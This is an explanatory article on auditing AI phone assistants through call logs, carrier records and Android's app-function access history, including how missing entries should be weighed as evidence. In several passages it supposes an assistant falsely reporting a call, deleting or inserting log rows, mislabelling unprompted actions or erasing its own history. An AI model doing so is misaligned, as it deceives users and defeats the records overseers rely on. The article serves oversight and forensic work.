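# Call logs and device records as evidence of what an AI assistant did

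## What it means to check an assistant's action against a record

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model that can answer questions and also act for its user, for example by sending a message, using an app or calling a business. Several companies now sell assistants that make phone calls. The Indian Express' *Google’s Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you* describes Google's Call for Me, released as an experiment on September 24, 2026. The owner of a Pixel 11 asks Gemini to call a shop, a restaurant or a doctor's office, and Gemini dials from the owner's phone and number. Meta's Muse makes calls for paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). Grok Bot calls a business and then sends the user a summary, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*. The user doesn't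 have to be on the line for any of these calls. They learn what happened from the assistant's report, and if they doubt it, they have to look for a record somewhere else.

Suppose an assistant reports that it rang a clinic at 10:02 to move an appointment. The user opens the phone's call log (the list of calls stored on the phone, which the user can read and delete) and finds no call to the clinic at 10:02 or at any other time that morning. There are at least six ways to end up here:

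- The assistant placed no call.
- The call left from the servers of the provider, meaning the company that runs the assistant.
- The call went through an internet calling app, which may keep its own separate list.
- The phone carried the call but never wrote an entry.
- The phone wrote an entry, which has since expired.
- Someone deleted the entry.

An assistant's report that it made a call is false only if it placed no call. A call can be missing from the user's log because it came from the provider's servers, and Google has phoned businesses that way for years. It unveiled Duplex, a system that phones businesses to book appointments, in 2018, and The Decoder's *Google wants AI to make some of your phone calls* reports that a later feature, Ask for Me, still runs on it. Google tells businesses that its automated calls come from a set of designated numbers. So a user of Ask for Me should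 expect no entry in their own call log, but a user of Google's similarly named Call for Me should expect one.

### Did it happen, who caused it, and why

A record may help establish whether the action happened, who caused it, and why. These questions need different evidence, so a record that settles one can be useless for another.

Even checking whether an action happened takes some care, because "rang the clinic" can mean that the phone dialled, that someone answered, or that the appointment was moved. Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you* notes that many businesses hang up on Muse. A four-second entry in the call log would confirm that a call took place but make it very doubtful that anyone changed an appointment.

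Attribution means establishing whether the user, the assistant or another program caused an action. Call for Me dials from the user's own number, so an entry with only a number, a time and a duration is just as consistent with a call the user made by hand. The user can also take over partway through, as Oberoi (2026) explains in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, so the assistant and the user may each conduct part of the same call. Forensic examiners face an older version of this problem in the Trojan horse defence, where a suspect blames malicious software for what the computer did. *Evaluating digital forensic findings in Trojan horse defense cases using Bayesian networks* proposes handling it with the same ratio of probabilities that applies to the missing call below.

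The reason for an action is harder still to establish. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. They first build a timeline of what the assistant did, then try to trace each action to its origin. They sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the assistant derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those nobody can classify. If a user typed "sort out my appointments this week" and the assistant called the clinic, even a perfect record of the call would not settle whether the instruction covered it. The model's stored reasoning may help, but some providers release only a summary of it.

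### Where the records sit

An action record is any stored entry indicating that an assistant did something, whoever stores it. There are five places to look for a record of a phone call.

The phone keeps a call log. Google's *Use Call Notes in Phone app* describes an option that puts a summary of the conversation next to the call's entry, with a full transcript and a recording. The operating system may also keep an activity history that lists which assistants acted and in which apps.

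The assistant software may keep a session transcript, a file of the messages, tool calls and tool results for one conversation. A tool call is a structured request by the model that other software carries out, such as dialling a number. Gruber and Hilgert found that every tool call in OpenClaw has an identifier that the matching result repeats, so an examiner can pair a request to dial with its result. The message shown to the user is separate from the tool call and its result. Droid Life's *Your Pixel 11 and Gemini are Going to Make Calls for You* (2026) gives Google's example, which begins "I've called The Pizza Place for you". That sentence comes from the system whose conduct is in dispute, so it can't corroborate its own claim that the call was made.

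The provider's servers may hold a record of the request, and also of the call if the provider placed it. Google says it monitors and records its automated calls to businesses. The telephone network keeps its own record of the call, known as a call detail record, for billing and operations. The clinic that was called has its phone system, its appointment book, and perhaps a recording.

What a searcher should expect to find depends on the route the call took:

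| Place | Phone dials | Provider's server dials | Internet calling app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone's call log | Normally an entry | No entry | Depends on the app |
| Assistant software | Tool call and result, if it keeps a transcript | Same | Same |
| Provider's servers | The request, if the model runs there | The request and the call | The request, if the model runs there |
| User's phone network | Call detail record | Nothing | Data traffic, but no call |
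| Clinic | Call from the user's number | Call from the provider's number | Call from whatever number the app presents |

The clinic's receptionist has to search for the call by time. Searching by the patient's phone number will miss a call that came from one of the provider's numbers, and the receptionist will honestly report that nobody rang.

Three more terms describe how a log can fall short. Coverage is the share of actions of a given kind that a log records. The kind must be stated because the same call log might cover nearly all calls from the phone's own dialler and none of those from a server. Retention is how long, or up to what size, a log keeps its entries. OpenClaw's runtime logs have short retention, since the software deletes log files older than 24 hours. Omission at source means that no entry for the action ever existed, so there is nothing in that log to recover, whereas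 a deleted entry may leave traces, such as a copy in a backup.

### How much a missing entry proves

People often wave away a gap in a log with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, define negative forensic evidence as the failure to find a trace after looking for it, and they argue that the saying can mislead. Sometimes the absence is strong evidence and sometimes it is worth nothing. The likelihood ratio tells which:

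LR = P(no entry | no call) / P(no entry | call made)

The top of the ratio is the probability of finding no entry if the assistant placed no call. It is close to 1, because phones rarely list calls that never took place. The bottom is the same probability if the assistant did place the call. All the figures that follow for the clinic call are illustrative. If the log records 98% of such calls and still holds them, the bottom is 0.02 and the ratio is 1/0.02 = 50, so a missing entry is 50 times as probable if there was no call. If the assistant would have placed the call through a provider's server, and the phone never logs such calls, the bottom is 1 and so is the ratio, which means the missing entry is not evidence either way.

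A ratio of 50 multiplies the odds the user had before opening the log, so it implies a 98% chance that the assistant made the call up only if those odds were even. If the assistant's reports of calls are right nine times in ten, the odds of "no call" start at 1 to 9, the missing entry moves them to 50 to 9, and the probability that there was no call is about 85%. If the reports are right 99 times in 100, the same missing entry raises that probability to only about 34%, so the call probably did happen.

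Usually the user does not know which route the call took. When one side of the ratio has several possible explanations, *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) shows how to give each a weight, multiply that weight by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, and add the results. If we leave the calling app aside and assume that a call, if there was one, had an 80% chance of being dialled by the phone and a 20% chance of being dialled by a server, the bottom of the ratio becomes 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.216, and the ratio falls from 50 to about 4.6. A perfect call log would only raise it to 5, because there would still be a 20% chance that a server dialled the call.

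The same calculation shows which second record is worth requesting. Suppose the phone network fails to record 1% of calls from the user's line, independently of the phone's own lapses. If the network has no record of the call either, the ratio rises only from 4.6 to 5.0, because a server's call would be missing from both records for the same reason. Now suppose the second record comes from the clinic's phone system instead, which misses 5% of incoming calls, whatever number they come from. It is less reliable than the network's record, but if a search by time also finds nothing there, the ratio rises from 4.6 to about 93.

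Retention and deletion also affect the ratio's denominator, the probability of no entry given a call. If the user checks the log so late that only half of that week's entries survive, that probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, and the ratio is about 2. How likely deletion is depends on who could have deleted the entry and who would gain from it. For example, a user who wants to blame the assistant for a missed appointment has a reason to delete the entry.

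Biedermann and Vuille (2016), in *Digital evidence, ‘absence’ of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning*, analyse a real case with the same structure. A man in Switzerland was in pretrial detention on suspicion of throwing a hand grenade at his estranged wife, and police found no signal from his mobile devices at the scene. The court observed, correctly, that this did not necessarily exclude his presence, but it left out that the missing signal is also more probable if he was somewhere else. With example values, including a 0.9 chance of detecting a device that is there, Biedermann and Vuille get a ratio of about 10 in the man's favour. By the same values, a detected signal would have counted about 470 to 1 against him, so the absence of a signal can be evidence and still be far weaker than its presence. They add that if the attacker planned ahead and would have switched off his phone,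 the ratio moves back towards 1.

The ratio also depends on which two accounts are being compared. *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples about spitting. If a victim says she spat on a suspect's T-shirt, and he says they never met, then finding none of her DNA on it favours him. If everyone agrees that someone spat on the victim and the dispute is over who, finding no foreign DNA on her shirt is neutral, because either culprit would have been equally likely to leave some. In the clinic example, a missing entry can count against "the assistant rang" when the alternative is "nobody rang". But it doesn't help decide between "the assistant rang" and "the user rang by hand from the same phone" if the phone logs both kinds of call equally well.

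Taroni and colleagues distinguish negative evidence, where someone looked for something and did not find it, from missing evidence, where there is no information on the point, sometimes because nobody looked. A call log that shows no call to the clinic is negative evidence, while a call detail record that nobody has requested is missing evidence and should not count for either side until someone requests it.

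*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) discounts for incomplete evidence more crudely, by raising the whole ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a ratio of 50 shrinks to about 7. (The paper calls that power a degree of "evidential coverage", which is different from a log's coverage, the share of calls it records.) But someone has to pick the power, whereas anyone with the phone can test its call log. Biedermann and Vuille recommend deciding, before looking, how much each possible result would count as evidence, and test calls are a good way to do that here. One or two are enough to suggest that a route leaves no entries, but to be 95% confident that the log records at least 98% of calls, a tester needs about 150 in a row without a miss.

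Few people reason this way about devices. Gruber (2025), in *Evaluative Assessment of Digital Evidence*, notes that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes advises using likelihood ratios, but that digital forensics applies them only in niche fields. Schramp and Gruber (2026) say that digital examiners typically judge the strength of evidence informally. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection, finds no automated detection system that reasons formally about whether its evidence is complete.

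### What each kind of evidence is good for

The inputs to the ratio come from different kinds of work. Platform source code and documentation show whether a route should produce an entry and how long the entry should last, though a manufacturer may ship something different. Laboratory examiners test this on a real system by performing a known action, comparing the storage before and after, and listing the traces. Their results strictly hold only for the version they tested. Experiments that compare assistants' own accounts with the records show how often a report of a finished action is false, which gives the starting odds. Gaps that people find in products already in use show where the system records no entry, even though customers had assumed it would.

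The theory of secure logging deals with audit logs, which are records kept so that someone other than the actor can later check what was done. An audit log can be tamper-evident, so that a checker can detect later changes to stored entries even if nothing prevents them. This helps against deleted entries but does little to reveal actions that were never logged. Legal cases and rules determine who must keep which records, for how long, and what a court may infer when a record is missing.

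## Phone call logs: how an entry is written and why one can be missing

On an Android phone, the call log is a database table with one row per call. The Phone app displays the table, but another part of the system, the Telecom framework, adds the rows. Google's Android Developers page *TelecomManager* describes Telecom as a central switchboard. It connects whatever carries a call, such as a SIM card or an internet calling app, with whatever shows the call on the screen. A call to the clinic over the user's mobile line passes through Telecom whether the user or an assistant dialled it.

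### From dialling to a row

Telecom writes the row only after the call has ended, so a user who opens the log while the assistant is still talking to the clinic won't find the call there. As each call disconnects, a component called CallLogManager checks whether to log it. In a copy of Android's source code that e Foundation hosts, CallLogManager skips calls that ended while the phone was still asking which SIM to use, explicitly cancelled calls, and external calls, which another device is carrying. It also normally skips the umbrella call that joins several people in a conference. Because cancelled calls are skipped, an assistant could start a call and cancel it, leaving a tool call in the session transcript with no matching entry in the call log.

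For a call that qualifies, the code that Liu, in *Refactor CallLogManager*, reorganised fills in more than a dozen values. Android Developers' *CallLog.Calls* lists the columns they go into. The main ones for the 10:02 call might look like this:

| Column | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 020 7946 0123 | The number as the user entered it |
| Date | 10:02:05 | When the phone created the call |
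| Duration | 400 | Length in whole seconds |
| Type | Outgoing | Other values include incoming, missed and blocked |
| Account | The phone's SIM service, plus an identifier | The line that carried the call |
| Features | Wi-Fi, high-definition audio | Technical properties of the call |
| Last modified | 10:09:00 | When something last inserted, updated or marked the row as deleted |

The date in the row is from before anyone answers, which matters when comparing the row with another record. The last-modified time is also worth checking in a dispute. In this example it matches the end of the call. A value several hours later would mean that something updated the row afterwards, possibly to alter the record, but possibly only because the Phone app filled in a contact's name.

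### Whether the row identifies the assistant

None of the call log columns listed by Android Developers identifies the assistant or other program that requested an outgoing call. The account columns come closest, but they identify the line. For a call over the SIM, they contain the identifier of Android's own telephony service, whoever started the call. A user can tell Google Assistant to call a business by name, and the resulting row would have the same account values as a row for a call dialled by hand.

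The log names an app only when that app blocks an incoming call. Two columns identify the app, and according to Android Developers, its name stays readable even after the user removes it from the phone. CallLogManager also reads an "initiating user" value, which refers to a user profile on the phone, not an app, and helps determine whose log gets the row. The published list of columns predates Android 17, so a newer phone could have columns that aren't on the list.

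A call log entry for a SIM call can support the claim that the call took place, but finding out whether the assistant placed it requires matching the entry's time against a session transcript or the operating system's activity history.

### Calls that get no row, or get it late

Some numbers are exempt from logging. Android Open Source Project's *Don't insert certain numbers into the call log* keeps certain sensitive numbers out of the log to meet regulatory requirements, using a list set for the mobile carrier or the country. An ordinary clinic is unlikely to be on either list. A separate setting controls whether emergency calls are logged, and in the version of the code that e Foundation hosts, they are left out by default. According to a comment in that code, some carriers require this, presumably to prevent accidental redialing. In Liu's version, Telecom notifies other components of a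 call's type and duration before it checks whether the number is exempt, so an exempt call might still leave a trace outside the log.

A row can also end up in a log that the user isn't looking at. Android supports managed profiles, which separate work apps and data from personal ones on the same phone. If a calling account serves several users and the call came from a managed profile, Liu's code puts the row only in that profile's log. A user who asked an assistant in their work profile to ring the clinic might search their personal call log and not find the call.

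After a restart, the user's data stays encrypted until someone unlocks the phone, so Telecom can't write to the main log before then. The Android Open Source Project's code for Android 9 puts the call's row in a temporary "shadow" store instead. When the main log starts, it copies the waiting rows across and empties the temporary store. The gap closes by itself, so it can only mislead someone who checks before the rows are copied, or an examiner who copies the phone's storage before the first unlock.

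An entry can also be missing because the phone failed to write it. CallLogManager passes each row to a background task, and Liu's version of that task catches any error and continues. A comment in the code describes such errors as very rare and gives encryption as an example. The Android 9 code describes another case, in which the user's profile shuts down just as the phone tries to insert the row. The phone then puts a warning in its diagnostic log and abandons the entry without writing it.

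A software bug can also leave a call out of the log. Ye (2019) fixed one such bug in Android's code in *Fix the missing call log*, but didn't specify in the commit message which calls had been missing. Test calls should therefore be made on a phone running the same software version as the phone in dispute.

### Rows that disappear

The call log has a size limit but no time limit. Jao, in *Merge changes from topic "increase_call_log_size" into main*, gives the default as 500 entries for each calling account, where an account is a SIM or a calling app. Each time the phone adds a row, it deletes all but that account's 500 newest rows by date. Jao's change lets manufacturers set a different limit for SIM cards, while calling apps stay at 500. According to a comment in the Android 9 code, without separate limits for each account, a misbehaving calling app could flood the log with its own entries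 and push out ordinary phone calls.

How long an entry lasts depends on how busy the line is. At 60 calls a day on one account, 500 entries last about 8.3 days (500 / 60), and at 8 calls a day they last about two months. Incoming and missed calls count too, because the deletion rule applies to every type of call. An assistant can shorten this period with its own calls. If it rang 20 shops from the user's line for every request, 25 requests would replace the entire log.

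The oldest surviving row from the same account shows whether this limit could explain a gap. The phone deletes the oldest rows first, so if that row is older than the disputed call, the limit did not remove the disputed row (assuming the phone's clock was right). If it is newer, the missing entry is close to worthless as evidence.

The separate limits have one exception. When the phone adds a row with no account attached, it follows an older rule and keeps only the newest 500 rows across all accounts. Liu's code removes the account from calls made through the phone's default emergency account. If a phone has two SIMs with 400 rows each, and the carrier allows emergency calls in the log, one call through that account brings the total to 801. The phone then deletes the oldest 301 rows, even though neither SIM had reached its own limit. The check against older surviving rows still works here.

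People can delete rows from the call log at any time, and so can apps that have Android's permission to write to it. The same permission lets an app add rows. An assistant with that permission could in principle delete the record of a call it made, or insert a row for a call that never took place. A disputed row is better evidence if the assistant's app never had the permission.

### Calls made through internet calling apps

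An internet calling app can manage its own calls and use Telecom only to coordinate with the rest of the phone. Android calls these "self-managed" calls and by default does not add them to the call log (Gunn, *Update Javadoc to clarify which calls are logged*). Since Android 9, an app has been able to opt in to logging, but only calls to a telephone number or an internet telephony (SIP) address qualified (Android Open Source Project, *Support third-party calling apps*). A call to a username inside an app could not be logged.

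Android 16.1 replaced this with a broader scheme. An app registers that it can return a call when the user taps an entry, and after that, Android Developers explain, the system logs all its calls automatically. Even so, a call can be missing from the screen for several reasons:

- The app never registered.
- The app marked that particular call as excluded from the log.
- The user switched off the shared call history for that app. On Android 17, this also permanently deletes all the app's existing rows.
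- The row exists, but the Phone app doesn't show it.

The exclusion setting matters most for auditing an assistant. If a company's assistant calls through the company's own app, the company chooses, call by call, whether the user's log gets an entry. A missing entry then depends partly on a decision by the party whose product is in dispute. Android Developers' *Bring Native Visibility to Your VoIP App Experience with Telecom’s Latest Alpha* presents the setting as a way to handle privacy and short-lived communication, which are reasonable uses.

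The Phone app can show internet calls from the database only if it specifically requests them. Google is also introducing the display of these calls in phases, starting with its own Meet app, and Phone apps use lists of approved apps to keep out spam. heise online's *Android* reports that WhatsApp appears beside Meet in a test version of Android 17. For now, someone checking an app's calls should query the database rather than rely on the screen.

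Older phones can also log calls inconsistently. In *Prevent self managed calls from logging when not indicated by PhoneAccount*, Menke found that a few parts of Telecom had started logging self-managed calls without checking whether the app had opted in. Those parts handle missed and blocked calls, so a phone's log could include an app's missed and blocked calls but not its completed outgoing calls.

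The new scheme makes it easier to match records. Wang's *Merge "Update Telecom API for the integrated call logs" into main* adds a column for a unique identifier that Telecom gives each call, and the app can store the same identifier with its own details of the call. An examiner with both records could match them exactly, without relying on times. However, Android Developers advise apps to check periodically which identifiers are still in the system log, and say that apps can safely delete their stored details for any that are gone. An app that follows this advice will delete its copy soon after the phone loses the row, so both records may be missing for the same reason.

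### iPhones

iPhones have shown calls from other companies' apps in the main call history for some time, as Android Authority notes, through an Apple framework called CallKit. A missing app call can therefore mean more on an iPhone than on an older Android phone, where most such calls never reached the log. It still isn't conclusive, because CallKit lets the app choose whether its calls appear in the recent list. Synchronisation between a person's Apple devices raises a separate problem, since an entry on one device may describe a call that another one carried.

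The 500-entry limit and the exemptions described above come from Android's code and may not apply to an iPhone. A few test calls through the same app, on the same iOS version, would better indicate whether that app's calls leave entries.

### Three routes for an assistant's call

If the assistant uses the phone's own line, as Google's Call for Me does, the call log should show an entry under the SIM's account. A missing entry is stronger evidence that no call was made than it would be for any other calling route, provided that the entry has had time to appear and the log still goes back that far. Calls made this way are also the hardest to attribute to the assistant rather than the user from the log entry alone.

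A call made through a calling app is less certain to leave a row, but if there is one, its account columns identify the app. If the app does nothing except make calls for the assistant, that comes close to showing that the assistant made the call. If the user also makes calls in the app, the row doesn't show which of them made this one.

On the third route, the provider's servers place the call. Google now has several features that work this way. With "Have AI check pricing", the user fills in a form about a service such as a car repair or a haircut, and Google calls several nearby businesses and emails the user their quotes. A US feature calls shops to check whether a product is in stock, and Google sends the user a summary by text, email or both. Google also tells businesses that it may call them to book an appointment for a customer or ask how long the wait is for a table.

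As with Ask for Me, these calls should not leave an entry in the call log on the user's phone, though that is an inference from how Android works. The user does have a dated email or text message to keep, but it comes from the company that placed the calls, and an email of quotes is not a list of every number dialled. If a garage is missing from the email, Google may have rung it and got no answer, or may not have rung it.

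The user's Google account may hold a little more evidence. Google recommends turning on Web & App Activity, which saves Search history, for the price-checking feature. A saved search could help show that the user asked about car repairs at a certain time, but the user would need call records from Google or the garage to show that Google called.

### Comparing the log with call detail records

The telephone network's call detail record is useful because neither the user nor an app on the phone can delete it. In *Review deleted call history*, a thread on Cisco's support forum about an office phone system, a user denied making an outgoing call. The call was missing from the list on their desk phone but appeared in the call detail record. The administrator wanted to know whether the user had deleted it from the phone's list by hand.

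Another member suggested a line to look for in the phone's diagnostic log, but when the administrator deleted an entry on a second phone as a test, no such line appeared. After more testing and help from Cisco, they identified the key presses that the phone records when someone confirms a deletion. Clearing the whole list produces the same events, so the diagnostic log could show that someone had deleted something, but not which call. The administrator of this office system could reach all three records, but the owner of a mobile phone usually has to ask the carrier for its records.

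For a mobile phone, the four possible combinations have different explanations:

| Call log | Call detail record | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Call | The line carried a call, started by the user or by a program |
| No entry | Call | Deletion, the size limit, an exempt number, another profile's log, or a failed write |
| Entry | No call | An internet calling app, a SIM on a different network, or a row that an app added |
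| No entry | No call | No call took place, or it went through a calling app or the provider's servers |

If the carrier has a record of a call from the user's line to the clinic at 10:02, the assistant's claim that a call took place is almost certainly true, even if the phone's log has no entry for it. The carrier's record doesn't show who started the call, because the network identifies only the line it came from.

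Small differences between the phone's log and the network's record are normal. The phone logs a call's start as the moment it created the call, so a network that starts timing when someone answers will show a later start. The phone also drops fractions of a second from the duration, and it may store the number as the user typed it, without a country code. So a search for the exact number and minute can miss a call that appears in both records.

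### Summaries, transcripts and recordings on the phone

A call log row doesn't include what anyone said, but Call Notes on recent Pixel phones can preserve it. A recording could also help identify who made the call, for example if the caller introduces itself as an automated assistant. It could also show whether the clinic agreed to move the appointment.

Call Notes only helps if it was running during the call. The user has to turn it on, and then either start it during a call or set it to start automatically for chosen contacts or for numbers outside their contacts. A test call would show whether it can run while Gemini is doing the talking. Google keeps the notes on the device and doesn't receive a copy, which protects privacy but means Google can't supply one later. Removing the entry from the call log also deletes the recording, summary and transcript, so a user who tidies up their call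 log can destroy the best evidence of what the assistant did. Users can also have the phone delete notes automatically after a set period.

Another Pixel feature, Take a Message, may save a message from the clinic. It answers calls that the user misses or declines, and keeps the caller's message on the phone as audio and text. If the clinic calls back to confirm the new time and the user doesn't pick up, the message is evidence from someone other than the assistant. It exists only if the user stayed off the call, because the recording stops as soon as they join. Users can choose to share these messages with Google, but a shared copy would be of little use for checking one call, because Google stores shared data without identifiers for up to two years and rounds the times to the nearest hour, according to its page *Learn how Take a Message keeps your calls private*.

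## What operating systems record about an assistant's actions

The call log doesn't distinguish a call that an assistant placed over the phone's own line from one that the user dialled. The operating system's activity history could show who placed the call. Android has code for such a history, but it was built for only one of the two ways Android lets assistants use other apps. An assistant might place a call without using either, because any app with permission to make calls can request one directly from Android's Telecom service.

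### Two routes into another app

The route with a history is AppFunctions, which lets an app offer functions that an assistant can call by name. Suppose the clinic has an app with a function for moving appointments. aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a guide to Android's source code, traces what happens when an assistant uses one:

1. The assistant searches an index on the phone for a suitable function.
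2. It sends Android a request with the app's name, the function's identifier and the details, such as the new date.
3. Android checks that the request comes from the assistant it names, that the assistant has permission, and that the function is switched on.
4. Android connects to the clinic's app, which runs the function.
5. The app returns a result, and Android passes it to the assistant.

The other route is screen automation, which Google calls Computer Control. It works even with apps that offer no functions. According to Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, an assistant preinstalled by the manufacturer can open an app on a virtual display in the background, take screenshots, and tap, swipe and type. Android asks the user for permission the first time an assistant tries to automate an app. The user can take over during a task, for example to confirm a payment, so a single task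 may include taps by both the user and the assistant.

utzcoz, whose analysis of the source code covers both routes, found no references from either one to the other. A log for AppFunctions therefore doesn't automatically cover screen automation.

### What a row contains

The AppFunctions access history is a small database with one row per request. Liao, in *Merge "Add AppFunctionAccessDatabaseHelper" into main*, defined its columns in a commit, which is a recorded change to the source code. For a request to the clinic's app, the row might look like this:

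| Field | Example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | com.example.assistant | The request, which Android checks against the real sender |
| Target app | com.example.clinic | The request, which Android uses to find the app |
| Interaction type | User query | The assistant, if it supplies one |
| Custom type | Blank | The assistant, if it supplies one |
| Link to the request | A link to the chat | The assistant, if it supplies one |
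| Thread identifier | a81f | The assistant, if it supplies one |
| Time | 10:02:05 | Android code running inside the assistant's own process |
| Duration | 1,400 milliseconds | Android's system process |

The row doesn't include the function, its arguments or its outcome. An assistant that moved an appointment, cancelled it or just looked up the clinic's opening hours would leave the same kind of row. Android had this information, because it needed the function's identifier to check that the function was switched on. Leaving it out protects the user's privacy, but the history can't be used to settle most disputes about what the assistant did inside the app.

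The fields also differ in reliability. Android gives every app its own numeric user ID and uses that ID to check that the sender owns the package name (the app's technical name) in the request. If a request passes this check, the assistant's name in it is good evidence that the assistant sent it.

The interaction type is weaker evidence. It can indicate that the action came from a user's query, a task the user had scheduled, or something else, but the assistant supplies this value itself and can leave it out. *Update AppFunction logs* includes tests in which the calling app sets the value on its own request. If an assistant acted without any instruction and labelled the action "user query", the row would contain that label. The interaction type therefore can't corroborate the assistant's account of why it acted.

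The link has a similar weakness. According to Liao's documentation, a privacy screen can use it to take the user back to the conversation that led to the action. But the link opens in the assistant's app, where the assistant's developer decides what appears.

Even the recorded time depends partly on the assistant. In Liao's *Add AppFunctionAccessHistoryProvider*, Android's client library reads the phone's clock before it sends the request, and that library runs inside the assistant's process. aospbooks lists checks on the sender and its permissions, but none on the time. An ordinary assistant has no reason to change the time, but a malicious one could in principle send a false one.

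### When Android writes the row, and when it doesn't

Android writes the row after the function has finished. MingWei's *Record AppFunction access after execution* added this step to both the success path and the error path, so a failed request also leaves a row. A row from 10:02 supports the claim that the assistant sent the clinic's app a request, but it doesn't show that the appointment was moved.

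A separate statistics log records the outcome of each request. It includes numeric identifiers for the two apps, the size of the request and the response, the time taken, and an error code, which is -1 for success. An examiner who obtained both logs could try to match them by app and time, but would have to account for the logs numbering interaction types differently. A 2 means a scheduled task in the access history and a user's query in the statistics log.

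The code suggests several ways for an action to leave no row in the history:

- The feature is off. The recording step checks two settings and writes nothing unless both are on.
- The assistant crashes. In the code that aospbooks reproduces, Android hands the result to the assistant before it records the request, and it skips the recording if the handover fails.
- The assistant cancels the request, or the request times out. Android can then ignore a late result, which would also skip the recording.
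- The database write fails. MingWei's code puts an error in the phone's diagnostic log and doesn't try again.

Crashes and cancellations matter most in a dispute because the clinic's app could already have moved the appointment. The user would see the change, but there would be no row, and the assistant would have no record of finishing the task. These cases are inferred from the code, so an examiner should reproduce them on a phone with the same software before relying on them.

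The code also suggests that some rows could be misleading. Android creates the object that triggers the recording before it checks who sent the request. If a program sent a request under another assistant's name, Android would refuse it, but the error path would still write a row with the false name. A row with an implausibly long duration, such as three days, probably records a refused request, because Android sets the start time only after it connects to the target app. If it refuses a request before then, the start time stays at zero and the recorded duration is the time since the phone last restarted.

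### How long rows last and who can delete them

MingWei's commit schedules a clean-up every 24 hours that deletes rows older than 30 days, but utzcoz gives the period as seven days. Google may have shortened it between the two versions of the code. An examiner who needs the real figure should check the oldest row on the phone. If a user discovers the problem only when they turn up for an appointment nine days later, the record would still exist under the 30-day limit but not under the seven-day one.

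The limit depends only on age, so an assistant can't push out older rows by making more requests, as it can in the call log.

An early version of this code shows how a retention rule can fail. Liao's first commit recorded each row's time as milliseconds since the phone last restarted, but the clean-up compared that time with a calendar date. On a phone that had been on for five days, a new row would have appeared to be from January 6, 1970, and the next clean-up would have deleted it. The history would have kept rows for at most about a day instead of the stated 30. Liao later added the calendar time to each request, and utzcoz describes the stored time as a calendar time, so the problem probably never reached users. The error is still a good reason to test retention rather than infer it from the source code.

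Another routine deletes every row that names a particular app, whether as the assistant or as the target. The published commits define the routine but don't show what calls it. The most likely trigger is a component called AppFunctionPackageMonitor. utzcoz says it monitors when an app's data is cleared, and aospbooks says it watches for apps being installed, updated or removed. Chiu's *Delete persisted historical app ops on package uninstall* similarly made Android erase an app's stored history of permission use when the user removes the app.

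If the access history works the same way, uninstalling the assistant also destroys the operating system's evidence against it. Uninstalling the clinic's app would destroy the evidence against every assistant that had used it. Android also lets an app clear its own data, so an assistant might be able to erase its own rows in the history without any special permission. Anyone who suspects an assistant should copy the history before uninstalling either app.

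In Liao's code, only software with a permission for managing AppFunctions access can read the history or clear it completely, and the interface for reading it is for system apps. The assistant can't edit the database directly, so this is a better record than one the assistant keeps itself.

Row numbers could help an examiner distinguish a deleted entry from one that Android never recorded. Liao's table uses a SQLite feature that never reuses row numbers, so if rows 41 and 43 survive but row 42 is missing, something probably deleted row 42. If the numbers have no gap, either Android never wrote a row for the disputed action or someone altered the database more thoroughly. The daily clean-up removes the oldest rows, so it normally leaves a gap only at the start of the list. A gap in the middle doesn't identify the app, but it is a reason to ask which apps the user has recently removed.

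### Screen automation

Android tracks which apps an assistant is currently automating. utzcoz describes a component that sends this list to the home screen, which can then mark those apps, and a warning that users see when an automated assistant tries to launch another app. The component's data covers current sessions. In the code that utzcoz analysed, only AppFunctions has a stored access history. Google's guide to Computer Control describes permission, automation and handover but doesn't mention a log.

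Android could distinguish the assistant's taps from the user's as they happen, because each assistant session has its own virtual touchscreen, keyboard and direction pad, with identifiers that differ from those of the real hardware. But when the assistant taps "Send" in a messaging app, the app sends the message under its own identity, just as it would for the user, and lists it as an ordinary sent message.

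A user's saved choice to "always allow" an assistant to automate apps can outlast the session. It is evidence that the assistant had permission, but not that it did anything on a particular day.

This gap weakens a missing row as evidence that the assistant did nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant had a 60% chance of using the clinic app's functions and a 40% chance of tapping through its screens, and that the history records 95% of function requests and no taps. If the assistant did act, the probability of finding no row is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43. A missing row is therefore only about 2.3 times as probable if the assistant did nothing as if it acted. Even an AppFunctions history that recorded every request would raise this ratio only to 2.5.

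### What Android 17 includes

All of this code comes from e Foundation's copy of Android's development branch, and a setting could turn it off. Some of it reached Android 17, often with "AppFunction" renamed to "AppInteraction".

Android Developers' *AppInteractionContract* describes a history that apps with permission can read. The history's interface exists in Android 17, since the Android Open Source Project's released branch includes tests for it in the suite that manufacturers use to check their phones' compatibility. The public documentation doesn't list the history's columns or specify how long its records are kept. AppFunctions is still "a beta/experimental preview feature", according to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*.

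The interaction type and the link also remain. Android Developers' *AppInteractionAttribution* has the same three types, with the same numbers, as the development code. It lacks the thread identifier that could connect requests from one task in the earlier code.

A newer Android feature may take over that job. Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession* describes sessions, added in version 37.2, in which an assistant can group its actions with the user's consent, so it doesn't have to ask again if it needs the same app twice during a task. Android closes a session that reaches its maximum lifetime. Android Developers' *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026), a list of changes generated on August 28, lists a new way to run an app function inside a session. An auditor could use a session to connect one instruction to everything that followed from it, if the history stores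 the session. The assistant still decides when to start a session and which actions to put in it.

The broader name could mean that Google intends the history to cover screen automation too, but the documentation doesn't establish that it does. A user could test this by asking the assistant to do something in an app that has no AppFunctions, then checking whether the history lists it.

### What users can see

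Most people will never query a database, so the phone's settings screens matter more to them. In May 2026 Google promised a view showing which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. The August 2026 beta of Android included an Agents page.

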